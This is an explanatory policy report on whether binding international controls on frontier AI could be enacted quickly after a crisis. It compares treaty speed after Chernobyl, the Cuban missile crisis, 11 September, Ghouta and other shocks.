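# Can binding international AI controls be enacted quickly after a capability jump or security incident?

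## What would count as a fast, binding international control on AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and other governments have to deal with the consequences. Since about 2019, governments have discussed common rules for AI in many forums. These discussions have produced many principles, summits and declarations but very little international law. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, by the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

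Many people who work on the problem expect a shock to change this. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues that an AI crisis could bring rapid and binding international rules if governments had prepared for it, because crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". The precedent people usually cite is the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, after which states agreed two treaties within months. Whether an AI crisis could lead to a similar result depends a good deal on what counts as fast, binding and a control.

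### Two kinds of shock

A forcing event (other writers say "warning shot" or "focusing event") is a shock that makes governments consider action they had been refusing to take. A frightening event doesn't qualify if governments still refuse to consider acting. Most of the difficulty is in getting governments from considering action to taking it.

A capability jump is one kind of forcing event. It is a sudden, visible rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a company might show that its new model can complete in a week, without human help, AI research that took its staff a year. No one would be harmed, but every government would learn at once that its forecasts were wrong.

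The other kind is a security incident, in which an AI system, or someone using or stealing one, breaches systems or causes harm. For example, thieves might copy the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone with enough chips can run) and use the model to shut down hospital networks in three countries.

A security incident and a capability jump point towards different remedies. After the hospital attack, the obvious demand is for better protection of weights, and perhaps for help in catching the thieves. After the research demonstration, the obvious demand is for some limit on what companies may train next. Wilkinson and colleagues use the categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* to sort possible AI crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure. Their examples include an engineered pathogen, an autonomous weapon that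 picks the wrong target, and a simultaneous outage at the main AI providers. All of these involve damage, so their case for crisis-driven rules is about incidents and applies less well to a harmless jump.

### What states would be promising

The least demanding commitment states can make is to notify each other. For example, a government might have to tell other governments when a model on its territory escapes its developer's control. Under this requirement, the developer could carry on much as before.

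A limit on conduct goes further because it requires someone to stop doing something. The usual proposal for AI is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses such a cap as the working example and points out that even a low cap would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

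A limit with inspection adds verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Finke describes the degree of international control that states accepted as unprecedented at the time.

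Only limits count as controls, whether or not anyone inspects compliance, so a duty to talk or notify does not qualify. This matters for the Chernobyl precedent because the two 1986 treaties require states to warn and help one another after an accident, but don't restrict how anyone runs a reactor.

A commitment is binding when it creates a duty under international law, through a treaty or a decision of the United Nations Security Council. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a British summit in November 2023.

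Making an international control legally binding adds only limited force. Finke assumes that states will have no technical means of switching off each other's data centres, and in that case expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation also gives states a reason to keep political commitments. A treaty is, however, somewhat more likely to survive a change of government. Chesterman recalls that the Biden administration put controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Leaving a treaty normally requires formal notice and a waiting period, which makes it at least somewhat harder to abandon.

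A treaty binds states, not the companies that build the models, so each party would need domestic law to apply the limit to its developers. Most have little existing law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, which is a much milder requirement than a cap on training. The sample excludes the United States and China.

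### Policy windows, and the example of ChatGPT

Political scientists have studied for decades why some shocks change policy. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on American health and transport policy, describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they must deal with. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier and for other reasons. The politics stream consists of public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the three meet and open a policy window, a short period when attention, a workable proposal and political support coincide. Kingdon gives much of the credit for using these windows to "policy entrepreneurs", people who already have a proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

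Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland compared several kinds of American disaster and found that the debate afterwards depended partly on whether an organised community was pressing for remedies. Scientists and engineers did this after earthquakes. Hurricanes largely lacked such a community, so debate after them tended to stay on relief.

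OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best AI test of these ideas so far. The chatbot reached 100 million users in about two months. Its release was sudden, and ministers learned of it when the public did. But it had no victims and no disaster zone, so it was almost purely a capability jump and only partly a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

The UN Secretary-General then set up an advisory body on AI, Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and governments on several continents founded safety institutes to test advanced models. None of these steps limited what anyone could build. By 2025, Chesterman recounts, the British and American governments had renamed their institutes and that year's summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name; many attendees found it closer to a trade show.

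In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was full but the international policy stream was nearly empty. No government had a draft treaty on training limits ready. The EU did have a draft law, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT. Legislators hurriedly added generative AI to the text before adopting it in 2024. One case proves little, but it fits the view that a shock mostly speeds up existing proposals. The politics were also unfavourable, so even a finished treaty draft might have failed.

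Kingdon's theory also describes policymaking within a single national government. A treaty on frontier AI needs policy windows to open in several countries at once, above all the United States and China. Anyone who applies the theory directly to international law will probably be too optimistic.

### Four clocks

Whether a control could arrive in time depends on four durations that run at very different speeds.

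The first is how long attention lasts. Nobody has a good general figure for AI. If the change of title at the 2025 summit is a fair sign, the concern with safety that ChatGPT set off lasted a little over two years. For binding controls, that is probably an overestimate, because governments may have stayed willing to talk after they stopped being willing to be bound, if they ever were.

The next factor is how long states take to agree on a treaty's text and bring it into force, which is when it starts to bind the states that have consented to it. The two Chernobyl conventions took months, but more ordinary treaties take years. Russia proposed a UN treaty on cybercrime in 2017, the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and it needs forty ratifications to enter into force. Even in the EU, which has a standing legislature, five years passed between the proposal of the AI Act and August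 2026, when the rules on AI models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). There are legal shortcuts, such as provisional application, in which states agree to apply a treaty before it formally enters into force.

Verification also takes time. Someone has to choose inspectors, decide what they may see, and give them instruments that all sides trust. This work can start late and continue long after the agreement is signed, so a limit may be legally binding from its first day while no party can tell whether the others are complying.

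The last measure of speed is the pace of AI development. In July 2026, Finke put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build is expected to take twelve. A treaty concluded within a year of the shock would be very quick by diplomatic standards, and a year is a reasonable meaning for "fast". But within that year, the country in second place could pass the level the leader had reached at the time of the shock, and a new data centre could be built and start training models. A cap based on the models that caused the alarm might therefore be out of date by the time it took effect.

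### What binds states in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The nearest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It has called the convention the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights (Council of Europe, 2026). An expert group has hosted negotiations on autonomous weapons since 2017, but by October 2026 they had made halting progress at best, according to Chesterman.

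The convention is designed to be legally binding, but it does not yet bind anyone. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. If all the missing ratifications had arrived on 5 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

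The drafting was slow too. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a decision by the organisation's ministers in May 2019, when OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2.

| Date | Step | Months since the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Ministers ask whether a legal framework is feasible | 0 |
| September 2019 | They set up a committee to study it | 4 |
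| December 2020 | The committee publishes its feasibility study | 19 |
| April 2022 | First of ten plenary negotiating sessions | 35 |
| March 2024 | Last session | 58 |
| May 2024 | Ministers adopt the text | 60 |
| September 2024 | Signature opens | 64 |
| May 2026 | The EU ratifies | 84 |
| December 2026 | Four ratifications still missing at the last listing | 91 |

ChatGPT was released at month 42, during the negotiations. The talks ended sixteen months later. According to Stoyanova's reading of the drafts, the final text offered less concrete protection than the one the negotiators had started with.

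The convention would do little to restrain frontier developers even if it were in force. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a frontier model appears to fall under this exclusion. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Opinio Juris' legal commentary *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that unclear scope was a serious weakness given how much of AI is in private hands.

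The convention's closest thing to a limit is Article 16, which obliges each party to assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. Parties only have to consider such a measure, and it would restrict how AI is used, whereas a compute cap would restrict how it is built. Each party designates its own domestic supervisory body and has two years to submit its first report. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention does not set out to regulate AI technologies "as such".

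The drafters were writing a human rights instrument, so holding all of this against them would be unfair. Stoyanova argues that the instrument's general wording need not make its duties weak, and that its principles could help develop human rights standards. The 2020 feasibility study favoured broad principles partly because more states would then agree to be bound.

Governments also could not easily turn the convention into a control after a shock. Every party must accept any amendment. China cannot sign because it took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the convention entered into force, and only if all the existing parties agreed to invite it.

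## Which past shocks produced binding rules within a year?

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013 each led to at least one binding international text in under a year, the quickest in 17 days. By comparison, the Council of Europe's AI convention has taken more than seven years so far.

These cases were chosen because they produced rules, so they can't show how often a shock leads to law. They are more useful for seeing what governments agreed to, what they dropped to reach agreement, and how much of the work had already been done. All four shocks killed people or nearly started a war, unlike a capability jump that harms no one.

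### Chernobyl: a duty to warn

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The most immediate complaint from many Western governments was that nobody had warned them. The Soviet government waited nearly three days to disclose the accident, and the delay angered them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

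On 21 May 1986, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene government experts, who negotiated in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the experts came from 62 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and agreed on two draft treaties by consensus. The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, 153 days after the Chernobyl accident, and fifty countries signed immediately.

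One treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state that has an accident to notify the agency and any state the fallout may reach "forthwith". The state must then share what it knows about the cause, the likely size of the release and the weather. The other treaty sets out how an affected country can ask for help, who directs the helpers and who pays.

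The experts could work this fast partly because they had drafts to start from. The IAEA had circulated model assistance agreements as early as 1967 and published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985 (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*). The Soviet Union had itself helped write the reporting guidelines. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when a reporter asked what difference a convention would have made in April.

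The IAEA also gave Cold War rivals somewhere to meet. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, argues that Western states and the Soviet Union would each have distrusted a conference called by the other, but both sides already belonged to the agency. That seems right, though we can't test what would have happened in 1986 without it.

The rule on entry into force saved more time. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day, so the convention entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October 1986. This makes the usual figure of six months a little flattering. On that date the convention bound three countries, two of which had no nuclear power stations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* gives the later dates:

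| State | Bound by the notification convention from |
|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Norway | 27 October 1986 |
| Soviet Union | 24 January 1987 |
| China | 11 October 1987 |
| United States | 20 October 1988 |
| France | 6 April 1989 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 1990 |

The gap mattered less than it appears to in the table, because most countries with working reactors said they would observe the convention voluntarily until it took effect. The Netherlands and North Korea also declared that they would apply it provisionally.

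### What the Chernobyl treaties left out

Nuclear weapons were the hardest subject. Many delegations wanted states to report accidents with weapons and fallout from weapons tests. The American expert told the meeting that, until the day before the compromise, he had been instructed to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. The chairman then proposed an extra article under which states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The Soviet, Chinese and British experts welcomed it, and all five nuclear powers later voluntarily pledged to report such accidents. India joined the convention in 1988, relying on those pledges, but complained that the text was defective without a legal duty to report these accidents.

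The threshold for reporting was the other weak point. The duty applies only if a release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. Italy's expert objected that both conditions had to be met and that the state where the accident happened would judge whether they were, and refused to join the consensus on this point. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay in April on a failure to recognise how big the accident was and to foresee that contamination would leave the country. If that was the real reason, the convention would have left the same judgement to the same officials. A duty to report dangerous AI incidents could easily have this flaw too.

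States knowingly left these things out. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". Sweden's expert expected neighbouring countries to settle details such as trigger levels among themselves later. States could also opt out of compulsory dispute settlement, and the Soviet Union, China and France did.

Blix said in September 1986 that the agency would also consider mandatory minimum safety standards, which neither treaty contained, but the push for a reactor safety treaty came only at an IAEA conference in September 1991. An expert group then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994. Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety* describes it as the first international legal instrument to directly address the safety of nuclear power plants.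 The convention entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, ten and a half years after the accident.

Even that convention imposes only light obligations. It applies only to civil power plants on land. Each state must license its reactors, review the safety of existing ones and report to the other parties, who question one another's reports at meetings about every three years. If a state can't bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, though it may consider its energy supply and the economic effects when choosing the date. The convention provides for no international inspectors, and its drafters wanted it to have an "incentive character".

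On-site checks grew quickly after Chernobyl, but only by invitation. The IAEA had been carrying out three voluntary safety reviews of operating plants a year, and it planned about twelve for 1987 and twenty for 1988. Within months, the accident led to binding duties to warn, but binding duties on how to run a reactor took more than ten years.

### Cuba: the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced this on 22 October and imposed a naval blockade, and for six days the two countries were close to nuclear war. Two very different agreements followed within a year.

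The first was the hotline, an idea both sides had included in plans for general disarmament before the crisis. An American draft treaty of April 1962 included a proposal for rapid communications between heads of government, and a Soviet draft had something similar by July. In December, just after the crisis, the United States proposed the hotline as something the two countries could agree on separately.

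The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* on 20 June 1963, and it entered into force the same day. Its two main paragraphs commit each government to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. An annex specifies a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, four sets of teleprinters from each side, and a formula for sharing the rental costs.

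The 1963 hotline memorandum does not define an emergency. The Americans had suggested that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line, and leaving this out greatly reduced the drafting. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control". The United States used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading the movements of its fleet. The memorandum did not limit the weapons either country could build, test or deploy.

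### Cuba: the test ban

The second agreement was the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It limited the conduct of the three countries that negotiated it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They negotiated the final text in ten days, after arguing about a test ban for eight years.

Public pressure for a ban on nuclear testing began in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll proved almost twice as powerful as expected and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks began in 1955. The main obstacle, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, was how each side would know that the other had stopped testing.

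An explosion in the air, in space or under water can usually be detected from far away, but an underground explosion may produce only a tremor like a small earthquake. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Then new data from American underground tests showed that telling explosions from earthquakes was harder than the experts had thought.

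The number of inspection visits came to symbolize the whole dispute. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three a year on its territory, while the United States lowered its demand to seven. They also disagreed over who would serve on the inspection teams, how much ground the teams could cover and whether Moscow could veto their work. The Soviets argued that inspections were a cover for spying, and Western governments argued that a ban without them would be an unsupported promise.

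Meanwhile, the three powers all refrained from testing from November 1958 on the basis of public statements, without a treaty. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it did so two days later. A government can drop a political commitment that quickly, whereas a party to the eventual treaty has to give three months' notice before it withdraws.

The solution was to ban only the tests that each side could detect with its own equipment. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of such a ban on 27 August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. In a speech on 2 July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban with the same scope.

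Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported on the first meeting to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev announced straight away that he would not accept any inspections, not even the two or three he had offered before. He compared the West's assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only mice when there was bacon in the room. But he said the two sides could sign a ban on tests in three environments, because it needed no inspections. Harriman replied that the United States would prefer to ban all tests but would accept this as a first step, and handed over the 1962 draft again.

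Both sides then kept other disputes out of the negotiations. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances and a freeze on military budgets, but didn't make either a condition. He also agreed to remove the mention of France from his draft. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after almost three weeks of debate. It entered into force on 10 October 1963, 353 days after Kennedy's broadcast.

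The missile crisis was probably one of several causes of this, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. It surely made both leaders more eager to reduce the danger, but the talks were still deadlocked over inspections the following spring. Harriman thought Khrushchev's first concern was his quarrel with China. In a cable of 18 July, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be the only one refusing.

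The superpowers also gave up fairly little by signing. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had already been enough tests and that a ban would not stop the arms race. The superpowers moved their testing underground, and France and China stayed out of the treaty. The Nuclear Museum credits the treaty with reducing fallout and with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive, but says it did little to limit the superpowers' arsenals.

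Compliance with even this limited ban was imperfect. The treaty also prohibits underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border, and some underground tests leaked radioactive material. American officials complained of Soviet "technical violations", but under a "gentlemen's agreement" neither superpower criticised the other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Both countries still kept to the main bargain and did not resume open-air testing.

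### 11 September: law for every state in 17 days

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The meeting took about five minutes. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on member states when it finds a threat to peace, so the resolution bound all 189 members immediately, without ratification.

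The resolution requires every state to make it a crime to raise money for terrorism, to freeze the assets of people who commit or assist terrorist acts, and to deny them safe haven. States apply most of these limits on conduct to private people through domestic law, which is also how they would have to apply a cap on training to AI companies.

The Council based these rules on a treaty that was not yet in force. In 1999 the General Assembly had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism, which needed 22 ratifications to take effect. By 11 September 2001 it had four. The American drafters of Resolution 1373 took several of the convention's main duties and made them binding on all states, including those that had not yet decided whether to join it.

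Resolution 1373 borrowed only part of the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. It left out the convention's description of the acts whose funding is forbidden and its guarantee of fair treatment for people in custody. The resolution does not define terrorism, and it has no end date. States had argued about the definition for decades, so including one would probably have delayed the resolution and perhaps prevented it.

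Lawyers soon questioned whether the Council had the authority to adopt Resolution 1373. It had often imposed duties in response to a particular conflict, such as sanctions on Iraq, but this resolution set general rules for all states with no time limit. Paul Szasz's article *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) treated the resolution as an innovation and cautiously welcomed it. Matthew Happold, in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003), argued that the Council had exceeded its powers, because the Charter authorizes it to deal with specific threats, not to make laws. Stefan Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) defended the practice within limits.

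A complaint about fairness underlies the legal argument. Fifteen governments made a rule for 189, and five of the fifteen could have vetoed anything that restricted them. But the objectors have to explain why states went along with it. Every member sent the Council at least one report on its efforts to comply, a better response than most treaties get.

States found it easier to report on the resolution than to comply with it. The resolution set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee and gave states 90 days to send their first reports, but the last of these did not arrive until 2003. Many poorer countries lacked the laws and bank supervisors needed to freeze assets, and the committee had no power to punish anyone. In 2004 the Council gave the committee a larger expert staff. In March 2005, three and a half years after the attacks, the staff made their first country visit, to Morocco, with the Moroccan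 government's consent.

Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012) found that more than 140 countries had passed or revised counterterrorism laws since the September 11 attacks, many with definitions of terrorism broad enough to cover peaceful dissent. The UN Security Council had required every state to punish terrorism but let each state define it. A hurried resolution that required states to stop "dangerous AI" without defining it would invite the same sort of abuse.

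The great powers did bind themselves this time, but the resolution required little that they were unwilling to do. President Bush had ordered terrorist assets frozen on 23 September, five days before the vote. Russia and China had their own reasons to welcome a general duty to suppress terrorism.

### Ghouta: inspectors in six weeks

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. UN investigators were already in the city looking into earlier allegations. They reached the site within days and confirmed the use of sarin on 16 September. Their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. The United States blamed the Syrian government, and Russia disputed this.

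President Obama had said a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". On 31 August he said he had decided on a military strike and would ask Congress to authorise it. The threat was serious but uncertain, because the British parliament had already voted against taking part and Obama might well have lost the vote in Congress. On 9 September the US secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over all its chemical weapons. Russia took up the suggestion the same day, and Syria accepted it.

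Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced a joint framework in Geneva on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. The framework was a political commitment that gave Syria a week to list its weapons and called for their complete elimination by mid-2014.

The plan became law through an existing treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention had been in force since 1997 and had 189 parties, a ban with detailed definitions, a manual for inspections, and an agency in The Hague to carry them out, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria, one of the few countries outside the convention, joined on 14 September and said it would apply it provisionally until it formally entered into force there a month later.

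On 27 September the OPCW's executive council set a timetable for destroying Syria's chemical arsenal and gave inspectors the right to visit sites that Syria had not declared, if another member state identified them. A few hours later, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to comply with the council's decision. These terms were much tougher than the convention's ordinary procedure, and they were ready 37 days after the attack.

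The first inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, during a civil war. Five days later, Syrian workers began destroying equipment under their supervision, and by the end of the month they had disabled the declared production facilities. Foreign ships took the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014. Destruction of the chemicals, abroad and on board an American ship, ran past the deadline and was complete by January 2016.

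Little of this speed would have been possible without the convention and the OPCW. The threat of American air strikes gave the Syrian government a reason to accept. Russia, its main protector, wanted to prevent the strikes and had the influence to make Syria go along. Russia also protected Syria in the drafting of Resolution 2118. Under the resolution, Syria faced measures under Chapter VII if it failed to comply, but the Council would need another vote to impose any, and Russia could veto them. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions that Western states had proposed over chemical attacks in Syria.

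By then the declaration was clearly incomplete. From 2014 an OPCW team kept finding gaps in it, including undeclared facilities and traces of undeclared agents. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2025, after President Assad's government fell, the OPCW said that more than a hundred undeclared sites might have been linked to the chemical weapons programme.

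The agreement was at least a partial success because it removed a very large stock of nerve agents and their ingredients from a war zone. But the inspectors' strong legal rights were of limited use when they didn't know where to look. The agreement also dealt badly with chlorine. The convention bans its use as a weapon, but chlorine has so many civilian uses that Syria had no general duty to declare or surrender it, and government forces later dropped it on towns.

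The United States and Russia gave Syria about nine months to destroy its chemical weapons but made no concessions of their own. Both were already parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both had missed its final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their own chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

### The price of speed

The rules came fastest where the governments writing them had least to give up. The Security Council took 17 days to restrict terrorist financing and 37 days to order Syria to give up its chemical weapons. A duty to warn other states after nuclear accidents took six months to become binding. The test ban, which required three rivals to stop tests they were conducting themselves, took almost a year, after seven years of earlier talks. Duties on how states run their own reactors took ten years. Five results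 from four shocks are a small sample, but the order is what one would expect if states are slower to accept limits on themselves.

A cap on frontier AI training would be among the slower controls to enact, because the United States and China would have to limit their own companies. The test ban is therefore the closest precedent. It sets a high bar, because by July 1963 the negotiators already had a draft, years of technical work on detection and a version of the ban that each side could verify from its own territory. Resolution 1373 would be a better model for a control that both powers wanted to impose on everyone else, such as a rule against sharing stolen model weights.

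The table counts days from the accident or attack, except for Cuba, where it counts from Kennedy's broadcast on 22 October 1962. "Text" means the day governments signed or formally adopted the text.

| Instrument | Days to text | Days to legal force | Days to first inspection | What it required | Did the great powers bind themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl notification convention | 153 | 184, for three states | No inspections | Notice only | Yes, between 1987 and 1990, but not for weapons |
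| Chernobyl assistance convention | 153 | 306 | No inspections | Cooperation on emergency help | Yes, also later |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 2,974 | 3,834 | No inspections, only peer review | Limits on how states run reactors | Yes, for civil plants |
| Hotline agreement | 241 | 241 | No inspections | Communication only | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 287 | 353 | No inspections, as each side used its own detectors | Limit on testing | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did; France and China did not |
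| Resolution 1373 | 17 | 17 | About 1,280, by consent | Limits on terrorist finance and support | Yes, at little cost |
| Resolution 2118 on Syria | 37 | 37 | 41 | Ban and destruction of weapons | No new limits on their own arsenals |

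## Why do most shocks fail to produce binding agreements?

Most shocks lead to no international law. Nobody has a reliable count, because researchers mostly study shocks that changed something, but failures are easy to find. Of six well-known shocks since 1979, two nuclear power accidents led to no new treaty, while a hole in the ozone layer led to one after 28 months. A banking collapse and a global cyberattack led to other kinds of rules. A pandemic that killed millions has led to an agreement that states cannot yet sign.

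### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people fled. American regulators rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect and compare plants. The market for reactors also shrank. A UN document covering 1979 records eight new orders and 14 cancellations worldwide, and lists public anxiety and regulatory uncertainty among the accident's effects.

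Foreign governments asked for the American reports, and some sent observers. But there was little demand for a treaty, because the harm had stayed in Pennsylvania and the United States could correct the faults itself.

Some useful groundwork followed Three Mile Island, though it is hard to say how much the accident contributed to it. Experts met at the IAEA in 1982 and 1984 to discuss accidents that cross borders. Their work led to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), under which neighbouring states "may wish to consider" arrangements to warn each other. The guidelines gave the Chernobyl negotiators a head start, but they already contained the weak two-part test for reportable accidents that Italy's expert objected to in 1986.

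The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power to a nuclear plant's cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Although the immediate cause was clear and the IAEA already had a treaty on reactor safety in force, the agency's members endorsed a non-binding action plan six months later.

In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required states to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and to pursue the same aim when improving old ones. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. In February 2015 the parties failed to agree on it and instead issued a non-binding declaration with similar aims. Having an institution and a written proposal was not enough to pass a rule that might have forced powerful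 states to spend heavily on their own reactors.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985, three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. The protocol entered into force in January 1989.

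The work began long before those 28 months. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985, two months before scientists reported the ozone hole, governments adopted a framework convention to which they could attach a protocol. The chemical industry had fought regulation for a decade, but the largest producer, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from substitutes.

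All of this makes the ozone hole one of the most favourable cases on record for limiting a commercial product, yet the Montreal Protocol still took more than twice as long as an AI control could take and count as "fast". The protocol did let governments tighten its limits as they learned more, and they soon did.

### The financial crisis and WannaCry

Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and the leaders of the G20 met in Washington two months later. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the whole financial system. In December 2010 banking regulators published Basel III, standards that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Under the reforms, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, regulators score the biggest banks, and a score above a set threshold automatically brings closer supervision and a higher capital requirement.

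None of this was done by treaty. The board's charter creates no legal obligations, and Basel III has legal force only where a country writes it into domestic law. Most major financial centres did so, though not always promptly. Britain delayed most of the final set of rules, agreed in 2017, until January 2027. Regulators could settle the standards quickly because they didn't need every parliament's consent first. Poorer countries that the crisis also hurt had little say.

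Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to the 2008 financial crisis as their main example of success. That seems fair if the aim is coordination, but the agreement between governments was a political commitment and not legally binding. The case shows that states can do a lot without binding law, at least in an industry that regulators in every major economy already supervised closely.
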